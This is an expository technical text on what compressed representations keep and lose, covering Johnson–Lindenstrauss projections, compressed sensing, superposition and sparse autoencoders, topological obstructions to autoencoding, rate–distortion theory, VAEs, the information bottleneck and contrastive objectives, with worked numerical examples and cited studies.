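Some uses of a representation, such as finding the nearest neighbours of an image, need only the distances between points. Linear compression can keep these without examining the data at all. A random projection multiplies each data point by a d × D matrix of independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that for any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some linear map keeps every squared distance between them within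 a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

At a slightly larger d, a random projection does this almost every time. With a tolerance of 10%, the formula gives about 11,800 dimensions for a million images and only about 17,800 for a billion. The data dimension D doesn't appear in the formula, so these results are the same whether each image has 150,528 numbers or 150 million.

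The logarithm comes from counting pairs. Each of the d outputs gives an independent estimate of the squared distance between two points, and the projection in effect averages them. The chance that the average is wrong by more than ε shrinks exponentially as d grows, whereas the number of pairs grows only as n². Keeping the first 11,800 pixel values would carry no such guarantee, because two images may differ only in the others. (Truncating an embedding can work if training has prepared the embedding for it.)

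Compression can preserve distances and still lose content. If the two-instrument signals are spread over thousands of measurements, the squared distance between two typical recordings is about 202, of which 200 comes from the private signal and 2 from the shared one. A 10% error is about 20, ten times the contribution of the shared signal. The lemma holds, but these distances give almost no information about c.

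### Sparse signals from few measurements

No linear map from p numbers to fewer than p is invertible, so arbitrary inputs cannot be reconstructed exactly. Compressed sensing theory deals with sparse inputs, in which at most s of the p numbers are nonzero. These inputs can be recovered exactly from only on the order of s log(p/s) measurements.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical theorem. For a suitable d × p matrix A, with d of this order, every s-sparse vector z can be recovered from the code Az. Among all vectors with the same code, the decoder chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Random matrices are suitable with high probability. Two different s-sparse vectors share a code only if A sends their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2s non-zero entries. A random matrix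 with enough rows sends no such difference to zero.

When 20 of 10,000 features are active, the formula s ln(p/s) gives 124, so a few hundred measurements should be enough for compressed sensing once the constant is included. On the same data, PCA with 124 dimensions keeps only 1.24% of the variance if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because all 10,000 eigenvalues are then equal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that every linear decoder faces this limit. Compressed sensing also uses a linear encoder, but it avoids the limit because its decoder is nonlinear and uses sparsity.

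Each layer of a neural network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it matters whether a weighted sum alone can read a feature from the code. Suppose each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space and the code is the sum of the active directions. Reading along one direction also picks up its overlap with every other active direction. To keep the total error below ε with s features active, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/s. Fitting p directions with overlaps that small takes about (log p)/(ε/s)² = s² log p/ε² dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that other designs can't do much better, because any fixed linear readout that works for every combination of s features needs nearly s² dimensions, while a nonlinear decoder needs about s.

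That is a worst case, in which all the overlaps push the reading the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features and requires only a high probability of success. About s log p dimensions are then enough, because overlaps of opposite sign largely cancel. Vompa argues that networks normally operate in this easier regime. If so, they can read many features linearly most of the time, with occasional errors on combinations whose overlaps don't cancel.

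### Networks with more features than dimensions

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a very small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The encoder was linear, and the decoder ended in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

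When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in one dimension each and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, and the code is the first minus the second. A decoder with a ReLU reads a positive code as the first feature and a negative code as the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel and the code is 0, just as it is when neither is active. At q = 0.05 this happens once in 400 inputs, and the decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare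 the features are. A researcher who tested the code with a linear decoder might wrongly conclude that it barely represented the features.

Superposition causes interference, meaning that an active feature disturbs the readings of others. In the pentagon, one feature active at a value of 1 gives readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting a constant from every reading can remove the positive ones, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this interference as the distortion that any lossy code introduces.

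Computing with stored features takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute whether pairs of features are present together. When few of these results are active at a time, storing p of them takes a number of dimensions proportional to log p. But a network of fixed depth and limited numerical precision needs a width of at least about √(p log p) to be able to compute any assigned list of p results.

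### Interference and the benefit of larger models

When many unit vectors spread out evenly in d dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/d. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use this to explain why the error of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. They trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting.

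With little superposition, the network represented the most common features and dropped the rest. Its error was roughly the total frequency of the dropped features, so how the error fell with the width d depended on the data. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the error came from interference between them. This error fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width halved it.

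Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They subtracted a constant for the part of the error that does not depend on model size. The remaining error fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 of the toy network. The squared overlaps between the models' token vectors also fell roughly as 1/d.

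The overlaps are weak evidence, because random vectors would show the same pattern. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the error due to the representation from the error due to the layers that process it. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in a language model while holding its size fixed. For now, superposition is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the trend.

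### Unpacking features with sparse autoencoders

If a language model stores its features in superposition, each of its latent numbers will mix several features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features. The encoder turns the d numbers from one layer of the model into a longer, sparse code, and the decoder rebuilds the layer's numbers by adding up one learned direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by that entry. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries. The approach resembles compressed sensing, except that the matrix A is unknown, so training has to find the directions as well as the feature values.

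The training objective does not always favour the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Although the data had only two underlying features, a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed entries scored better on the objective, which combines error and a penalty, than the best one with two entries. A sparse autoencoder with many entries therefore doesn't show that the model has that many features.

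A failure called absorption occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always begins with S, so an autoencoder could represent it with two active entries, one for "begins with S" and one for "short". But it can get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty by including the S information in the entry for "short" and leaving the general entry at zero. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, where an entry that responded to words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Someone who relied on that entry to detect the letter would miss such words without warning.

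Common measures of quality do not reliably detect these problems. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The share of variance explained is also a poor measure of quality, for the same reason as in the two-instrument example. In one experiment on a proprietary model, researchers isolated a component with 6 to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping it for the matching component of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. Nobody appears to have replicated this result, but it suggests that an autoencoder could reconstruct most of the variance and still omit the part that affects behaviour.

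Sparse autoencoders are most useful for proposing features that nobody thought to look for. When the feature is known in advance, labelled examples work better. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on 500 concepts in which five methods trained with labels all detected the concepts more accurately than entries from sparse autoencoders did.

Absorption can occur even when every feature has its own dimension, so none of this is evidence against superposition. But it does raise the question of whether a model's activity determines a unique set of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that it can, in a limited sense. If the true features occur in all combinations, any other efficient set that reproduces the activity exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. The features "short" and "begins with S" don't meet this condition, because the word "short"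 never appears without its first letter.

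## What nonlinear compression loses: continuity and precision

A linear encoder with d below D always gives some pairs of different inputs the same code. A nonlinear encoder can avoid this because, as Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s, a line has as many points as a square or a space of 150,528 dimensions. For example, alternating the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 1 combines them into a single number, so 0.1234 and 0.5678 become 0.15263748. Taking every other digit recovers both numbers exactly.

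Any rounding or noise in such a code can produce a completely different data point. The code 0.50000000 stands for the pair (0.5, 0), and 0.49999999 stands for (0.4999, 0.9999). The codes differ by only 0.00000001, but the second number in the pair changes by almost its entire range. The decoder is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in its input can cause a large change in its output.

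In 1890, Giuseppe Peano showed that a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square, so a decoder from one dimension to two can be continuous. However, the curve visits some points more than once, and an encoder that chooses one position on the curve for each point must be discontinuous somewhere. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so an autoencoder built from them needs both the encoder and the decoder to be continuous.

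### How many dimensions a continuous code needs

L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911 that no continuous one-to-one map takes an open set of m dimensions into a space of fewer than m. In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) use this to show that if the latent dimension d is less than the data manifold's dimension m, then every patch of the manifold, however small, has a positive lower bound on the worst-case reconstruction error of any continuous encoder and decoder.

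The simplest case is a surface (m = 2) encoded as a single number (d = 1). On a circle drawn on a flat part of the surface, the difference between a point's code and the opposite point's code changes sign after half a turn, because the two points have swapped places. If the encoder is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere in between, so two opposite points share a code. The decoder gives the same output for both, and that output is at least one radius away from one of them. For larger d, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees such a pair on a d-dimensional sphere, which fits inside any patch of a manifold with m greater than d.

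Even d = m may not be enough. *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume* (Chen and Fuge, 2024) proves that if a continuous autoencoder reconstructs the data without error, its encoder must be an embedding of the data, which is a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. Whether an embedding into d dimensions exists depends on the overall shape of the data as well as on m.

Hassler Whitney showed that any smooth m-dimensional manifold fits in 2m + 1 dimensions without any of its points merging. The idea is to start with the manifold in N dimensions and flatten it along one direction at a time. Flattening merges two points only if the line between them runs in that direction. Choosing two points on the manifold takes 2m numbers, so the directions of these lines form a set of at most 2m dimensions. The set of all directions in the space has N − 1 dimensions. As long as N − 1 is greater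 than 2m, the manifold can therefore be flattened along some direction without merging points. This can be repeated until N = 2m + 1. A stronger form of the theorem, with a harder proof, lowers the number to 2m.

Twenty latent dimensions are therefore always enough for data with m = 10, and 86 are enough for ImageNet if its estimated m of 43 is right. Both numbers are tiny compared with 150,528. However, the theorem assumes that the data lies on a single smooth manifold, and it guarantees only that a suitable encoder exists.

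### Angles and rotations

An angle is one-dimensional but needs two latent numbers. If the code is the angle in degrees, the neighbouring directions 359° and 1° have codes 358 apart. When the input does not determine which of the two is correct, a network trained with squared error does best by predicting their average, 180°, which points the opposite way. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) has no such jump. No other single number would help, because the opposite-point argument applies to the circle of directions itself.

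A rotation in three-dimensional space takes three numbers to describe locally, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle of the turn. Each rotation can be represented as a point in a solid ball, with its direction from the centre giving the axis and its distance giving the angle, up to 180°. Opposite points on the ball's surface represent the same rotation, because a half-turn about an axis is the same as a half-turn about the reversed axis. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses known results in topology to show that a continuous code for all rotations needs at least five numbers. Quaternions, the four-number code common in computer graphics, don't provide a continuous code because each rotation has two of them, q and −q, and any rule for choosing between them is discontinuous somewhere.

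Zhou and colleagues also propose a six-number code, which consists of the first two columns of the 3×3 rotation matrix. All three columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the first two determine the third. The decoder can also repair imperfect codes by rescaling the first column to length 1, removing the part of the second that overlaps with the first, rescaling what is left, and computing the third column from the other two. Projecting some of the six numbers reduces the code to five.

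To compare the codes, they trained networks to convert rotation matrices into each of them, used a fixed formula to convert back, and tested the result on 100,000 rotations. With three or four numbers, most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°. With five or six, no error exceeded 2°. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) suggests that training suffers because an almost correct answer near a jump can receive a large error, which pushes the network towards other wrong answers.

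The five-number code did not always work as well as the six-number one. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to estimate the rotation of an aeroplane represented as a cloud of points, the five-number code did worse than the six-number one but better than the codes with three or four. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the projection distorts the training signal. Predicting all nine matrix entries was also worse than predicting six, so the six-number code's advantage does not come simply from having more outputs.

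These results raise the number of dimensions needed for the rendered scenes. If the views share only the object's rotation, and the object can take every orientation, then n_c is 3 but a continuous code for the content needs five dimensions. Coding all ten factors separately would take 15: three for position, five for rotation, two for each of the three hues (which run around a colour wheel), and one for the spotlight's position. The problem doesn't arise in the theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which assumes that the n factors range over an open region of n-dimensional space, so n dimensions are always enough.

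### What a too-narrow autoencoder does

In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder with one latent dimension on 1,000 evenly spaced points around a circle. The codes changed steadily around most of the circle, then ran back through the same values within a short arc. Points in this arc therefore shared codes with points elsewhere, and the decoder scattered them around the circle. This fold in the encoding made the reconstruction look torn, with an error at the tear about 1,000 times that of a typical point.

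Wider and deeper networks, other activation functions and a different training algorithm changed the size of the gap somewhat but did not close it. Thinning out the data in one part of the circle moved the gap there, because fewer points are then reconstructed badly.

A sphere is a two-dimensional surface, so m = 2. With two latent dimensions (d = m), the autoencoder punctured the sphere near one point and reconstructed the rest well. With one (d < m), it reconstructed a single curve on the sphere and did badly almost everywhere else. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, repeated the two-dimensional case with 400,000 training points and found the same local failure. The failure disappeared when they used three latent dimensions or a spherical latent space.

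*Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) proves that when d = m, some autoencoder reconstructs such data as accurately as desired outside an arbitrarily small region. The average squared error can therefore be as close to zero as one likes, but the largest error can't be made arbitrarily small. On a circle of radius 1, some point is always reconstructed a distance of 1 or more from its true position.

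Requiring a low average error does not strictly rule out d below m either. A decoder with one latent number could trace closely spaced rows back and forth across a square, while the encoder sent each point to the nearest row. Moving the rows closer together would reduce the error. The encoder would have to change its output very quickly in the strips between rows, and points there would be reconstructed incorrectly, but the strips could be arbitrarily thin. Continuous functions can do this, but in practice they would have to be extremely steep and the code extremely precise. The networks that Batson and colleagues trained on the sphere did not learn such a solution.

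Having enough latent dimensions does not ensure that training finds an embedding. Batson and colleagues described each point on the surface of a doughnut with four numbers and trained an autoencoder to compress them to three, which is enough for an embedding. Training occasionally produced a doughnut shape, but more often one pinched in two places. On 3D rotations, their errors with five latent dimensions were of the same order as with three. Zhou and colleagues got much better results with five, but they supplied the decoder as a formula, whereas Batson and colleagues learned it. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though the networks and training also differed.

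Whether a tear matters depends on how the autoencoder is used. Physicists train autoencoders on ordinary particle collisions, then treat collisions that are reconstructed badly as candidates for new physics. Batson and colleagues simulated collisions that produce three particles, whose possible momenta form a five-dimensional sphere, and left one range of energies out of the training data. An autoencoder with d = 5 reconstructed the omitted collisions as accurately as the others, while ordinary collisions near the tear had the largest errors. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to train several encoder–decoder pairs that each cover part of the manifold, as an atlas covers the globe with overlapping maps.

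### Mutual information and what processing cannot restore

Because one very precise number can stand in for several, a limit on d does not by itself limit how much a code contains. For that, one has to count bits. The mutual information between the data X and the code Z is

I(X;Z) = E[log₂ ( p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)) )],

where p(x,z) is the joint probability of a data point and its code, p(x) and p(z) are their separate probabilities, and E is the average over all pairs. It measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the data. If the code identifies one of seven equally likely objects and nothing else, the mutual information is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the code is independent of the data, it is zero. Stretching or bending the code in any invertible way leaves it unchanged.

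The data-processing inequality states that if Y is computed from Z alone, Y cannot contain more information about X than Z does, or I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) applies this to neural networks, where no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. This is why no later step could recover the two instruments' shared signal once PCA had dropped it.

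The inequality also applies to content. An encoder receives information about the content only through the data, so its code can't contain more bits about the content than about the data as a whole. A code with a rate of 2 bits cannot always identify which of seven objects is in the picture, even if it has 1,000 dimensions. But a high rate doesn't guarantee that the code identifies the object, since the bits may all describe style.

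### How a limit on bits removes dimensions

Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, asks how few bits are enough for a given accuracy. The rate is the mutual information between the data and the code, and the distortion is the average reconstruction error, here the squared error Δ. For a single normally distributed number with variance v, the lowest possible rate is

R(Δ) = ½ log₂(v/Δ) for Δ below v,

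and zero otherwise. Each bit cuts the error to a quarter. (Reaching this limit exactly generally requires encoding many data points together.)

Suppose the data consist of three independent, normally distributed components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and the code may use 2 bits. With no bits, the best reconstruction is the average, and the errors equal the variances. A small fraction of a bit removes the same share of any component's error, so it reduces the total error most when used on the component with the largest error. The first bit should therefore go entirely to the first component, which lowers its error from 4 to 1. The first two components then have equal errors, so the second bit should be split between them, which lowers both errors to 0.5. The third component gets no bits because its error is only 0.25 to begin with.

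| Variance | Bits | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total: 5.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. The water level, here 0.5, is the error that remains in every component whose variance is above it, and components with variance below it receive no bits. Dividing the 2 bits equally among the three components would give a total error of 2.08 instead of 1.25. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) restates the rule for correlated data, where the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, as in PCA.

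The best code in this example uses two dimensions, although nobody set that number. With a budget of up to 1 bit it would use one dimension, between 1 and 3 bits two, and above 3 bits all three. PCA with d = 2 also drops the third component, but it keeps the other two exactly, which would take infinitely many bits.

*Scalar Lattices and Probabilistic Shaping for Dithered Wyner-Ziv Quantization* (2025) gives the form of the best reconstruction. It multiplies each component above the water level λ by 1 − λ/v, with some added noise, and sets each component below it to zero. In the example, the first component keeps 87.5% of its size and the second only half. As the budget shrinks, a component therefore decreases gradually until it reaches zero.

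Like PCA, reverse water-filling favours high variance. For one of the two instruments, with variances of 100 for the private signal and 1 for the shared one, the best code uses its first ½ log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits entirely on the private signal. Below that rate, the code contains nothing about the shared signal, however many latent dimensions it has. PCA recovered the shared signal with a second dimension only because its precision was unlimited.

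### Where the rate of an encoder comes from

An ordinary encoder has no finite rate. If the data vary continuously and the encoder is a fixed continuous function whose outputs also vary continuously, each additional binary digit of the code reveals roughly one more bit about the data, and the digits never end. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the mutual information between the data and the code is then infinite, and *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves the same for almost all non-trivial networks with common activation functions. This holds for any number of latent dimensions. The second paper warns that finite estimates of the mutual information reveal more about the estimator and the dataset than about the network.

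*GILBO* (2018) points out two exceptions: a function that outputs only the sign of a number carries just 1 bit, and computers round their numbers. It calculates that a 32-bit number between −1 and 1 can carry 26 bits. If one such number had to describe all ten factors of a rendered scene equally well, each factor would get 2.6 bits, enough to distinguish about six values. Sixty-four such numbers could carry up to 1,664 bits. These limits come from the number format and are usually too loose to force an encoder to discard much.

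Adding random noise to the code gives a tighter limit. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes how noise turns each code into a small cloud. The more the clouds of different inputs overlap, the less information the code carries about which input produced it. If a normally distributed code has variance 15 and the noise has variance 1, the rate is ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. Multiplying the encoder's outputs by ten would raise the rate to 5.3 bits, so noise limits the rate only if something also restricts the size of the codes.

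A variational autoencoder (VAE) restricts both. For each input, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent dimension, and the code is a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the difference between this distribution and a fixed one, the prior, which usually has mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one dimension, in bits, is

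(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2).

The term μ² penalizes large codes, and −ln σ² penalizes small amounts of noise. Suppose that σ² is 1/16 for every input and that the means are normally distributed around 0 with variance 15/16. The average penalty is then 2 bits, which is also the mutual information between the data and this dimension.

The two agree here because the codes of all inputs, taken together, have exactly the distribution of the prior. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) explains that, in general, the average penalty equals the mutual information plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the information in the code. For this reason, Alemi, Poole and colleagues call it the rate in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017), and describe VAE training as minimising distortion plus β times the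 rate. The standard VAE has β = 1, and a larger β penalises the rate more heavily.

For normally distributed data, this objective reproduces reverse water-filling. If the decoder models the data as scattered around its output with a fixed variance s² in each dimension, a component with variance v and remaining error Δ contributes Δ/(2s²) + (β/2) ln(v/Δ) to the objective, apart from a constant. The minimum is at Δ = βs², which is the water level. With β = 1 and s² = 0.5, a VAE with three latent dimensions would ideally use a total of 2 bits for the components with variances 4 and 1 and leave one dimension unused, because encoding the third component would increase the objective.

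The rate can also fall much further than the data require. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden variable with two values, adding enough noise that each observation carried about 0.72 bits of information about the variable. A VAE with a very flexible decoder learned the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0003 bits, because the decoder could produce the right distribution without using the code. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.72 bits, it matched the distribution just as well, and its codes separated the two hidden values.

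## How the training objective decides what is kept

A limit on dimensions or bits restricts how much a representation can hold, and the training objective determines what goes into it. Suppose three encoders each output three numbers for the rendered scenes, which show one of seven objects and vary in ten factors. An autoencoder would use its three numbers for whatever changes the pixels most, such as the hue of the ground. A classifier trained to name the object could discard all ten factors. Training a contrastive encoder on pairs that differ only in hue would push it to discard hue and represent position and rotation.

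### Reconstruction keeps what changes many pixels

Squared error adds up over pixels, so the more a property changes the pixel values, the more it contributes to an autoencoder's training error. A bird that fills 1% of a photograph accounts for roughly 1% of the error, even if the bird is the only thing we need to identify. PCA dropped the two instruments' shared signal for the same reason.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this effect on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They trained a classifier on images reduced to the principal components with the most variance, which together held 90% of it, and the classifier reached 45% accuracy. On images reduced to the components with the least variance, which held only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets of components overlap.)

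The experiment shows that much of the information about an image's class lies outside the components that a narrow autoencoder would keep. It doesn't show that a typical low-variance component is more informative than a high-variance one, because the low-variance set contains far more components. The sets differ in size because the variance of natural images falls very quickly from one component to the next.

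How much a narrow autoencoder loses depends on the images. For pictures without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun calculated that a linear autoencoder whose latent dimension d is 20% of the data dimension D keeps most of the information a linear classifier needs. For TinyImageNet, the share of that information it kept grew in proportion to d and reached 100% only at d = D. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance components first and the rest exponentially more slowly, which may explain why recognition keeps improving long after the reconstructions look good.

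Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful a representation is. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet, also using the class labels to train one of each pair. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. With enough latent dimensions, an encoder can support both good reconstruction and good classification, but the reconstruction objective does little to favour such an encoder.

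### What noise and masking change

One defense of reconstruction is that denoising and masked autoencoders have to restore a damaged input instead of copying it, and the type of damage affects what they learn.

Suppose that a component of the data has variance v and that the damage adds independent noise with variance a to it. The best linear guess at the clean component reduces the squared error by

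v² / (v + a).

An encoder with d latent dimensions keeps the d components with the largest values. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, a is the same for all components and the value still rises with v, so the encoder keeps the same components as it would without noise. This is why Balestriero and LeCun could prove that adding such noise does not change what a linear classifier can get from a linear autoencoder.

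Masking can change which components an autoencoder keeps. Suppose the data has three pixels. The first two always show the same signal, with variance 1, and the third shows unrelated noise with variance 4. The direction that combines the first two pixels has variance 2, less than the noise, so an ordinary autoencoder with d = 1 keeps the noise. A masked autoencoder keeps the signal instead, because it can predict a hidden first pixel from the second but can't predict a hidden third pixel from the other two.

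Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give the general form for a linear encoder with one latent dimension. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data and r the direction the encoder reads. Ordinary reconstruction rewards rᵀΣr, the total variance along r. Masked reconstruction rewards a multiple of rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r, which leaves out each pixel's own variance and counts only the covariances between pixels. They prove that when noise is stronger in some pixels than others, a masked autoencoder can find a direction that overlaps with the shared signal from a number of samples proportional to D. Under some conditions on the noise, PCA fails with any fixed multiple of D samples.

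The theorem assumes that noise is independent across pixels. In the earlier example of two instruments, the strong private signal appears in both numbers an instrument records, so masking one and predicting it from the other would still favour that signal. The background of a photograph is similar, because its neighbouring pixels predict each other well.

Masking has mixed results on real images. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that it helps on CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification are poorly matched. On images of Arabic digits, where the two are already well matched, every mask shape they tried was harmful except single-pixel masks. They also cite an increase in masked autoencoders' ImageNet accuracy from about 50% without masking to 74% with it.

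### Supervised training and the information bottleneck

A classifier's training objective penalises wrong labels, so it rewards only information that separates the classes. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a mathematical version of this idea in 1999, the information bottleneck. For data X, label Y and code Z, it looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the rate, the second is the information about the label, and β sets the trade-off between them. If the task is to name one of seven equally likely objects, the ideal code for a large β carries only the 2.8 bits needed to identify the object, and nothing about its position, rotation or colour.

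Trained classifiers often approach this state in their last layer, where the codes of all training images in a class gather around one point. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse in 2020. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, points out that it loses information about individual images. If every teapot has the same code, a program that uses only the code must give the same answer for every teapot, so it cannot estimate any particular teapot's angle. Codes that cluster without fully collapsing may still contain the angle.

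Researchers dispute whether networks compress in the information bottleneck's sense. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that a network first gains information about the labels and then, in a second phase of training, loses information about the input. They linked this second phase to good performance on new data. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase depended on the activation function. It appeared in networks whose units level off at −1 and 1, but generally not in networks with ReLU units, which still performed well on new data.

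The disagreement is partly about measurement. The mutual information between continuous data and the output of a fixed continuous encoder is usually infinite, so earlier researchers sorted the outputs into bins to get a finite number. When the units' activations level off, their outputs pile up in the outermost bins, and the measured information falls even if the exact outputs still identify the input. Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by adding noise inside the network. They still observed compression, and traced it to the codes for inputs of the same class clustering together.

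The clustering seems well established, but the claim that good classifiers must discard information does not. The invertible classifier i-RevNet keeps all the information in its input until its final step and is still accurate. Supervised training reliably makes the label easy to read from the code, but how much other information the code keeps depends on the network.

### InfoNCE as alignment and spread

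Contrastive learning replaces labels with pairs of views. Its most common objective, InfoNCE, is a matching test. The encoder f receives a view x and K candidates, of which one, x⁺, is the true partner and the others come from different images. With every code scaled to length 1, the dot product f(x)·f(x_j) measures how similar two codes are, and the loss is

L = −E[ log ( e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / Σ_j e^(f(x)·f(x_j)/τ) ) ].

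The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. If the encoder maps every input to one point, each of 256 candidates gets a probability of 1/256, and the loss is 8 bits. The loss is near zero when the encoder reliably identifies the partner.

Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the loss in two:

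L = −E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ]/τ + E[ log Σ_j e^(f(x)·f(x_j)/τ) ].

The first part of the loss falls as partners' codes move together (alignment). The second falls as the codes of different images move apart (spread, which Wang and Isola called uniformity when they analysed the loss this way in 2020). Other methods have the same structure. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) write several common objectives as a term for how well one view's code predicts the other's plus the entropy of the codes, which measures their spread.

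Together, the two parts explain why contrastive training favours shared information. If two views of a rendered scene differ in hue, a code that depends on hue differs between them, which worsens alignment. Position and rotation can spread the codes of different scenes just as well without worsening alignment. Mikulasch and Zenke caution that the objectives they study are guaranteed to remove all private information only if d matches the number of shared signals.

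In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), Tian, Sun and colleagues tested which information an encoder keeps. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that shared the digit, its position, the background or some combination of these. After training, they froze the encoder and fitted linear predictors to its codes. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time for both the digit and the background, since each had ten classes.

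| What the views share | Errors on the digit | Errors on the background | Error in the digit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

When the views shared one factor, the codes represented that factor much better than the others. But they sometimes kept information that the views did not share. When the views shared only position, the codes still predicted the digit far better than chance.

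### The case for keeping only what views share

Tian and colleagues argue that discarding private information is an advantage. They call an encoder sufficient if its code for view v₁ keeps all the information v₁ contains about v₂, so that I(f(v₁);v₂) = I(v₁;v₂). A sufficient encoder is minimal if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about v₁.

Suppose the task is to predict a label y, and the two views share all the information about y in the original image and nothing else. A minimal sufficient code then contains exactly the information the task requires. A predictor trained on this code has no irrelevant detail to fit by accident, so it should need fewer labelled examples. The best views therefore share as little as possible while each keeps all the information about y.

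Their experiments support this for image classification. They cut two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each photograph and increased the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell, which fits the idea that close patches share irrelevant detail and distant ones share too little. Stronger random alterations also helped on ImageNet, where accuracy reached 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that makes views by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring an image.

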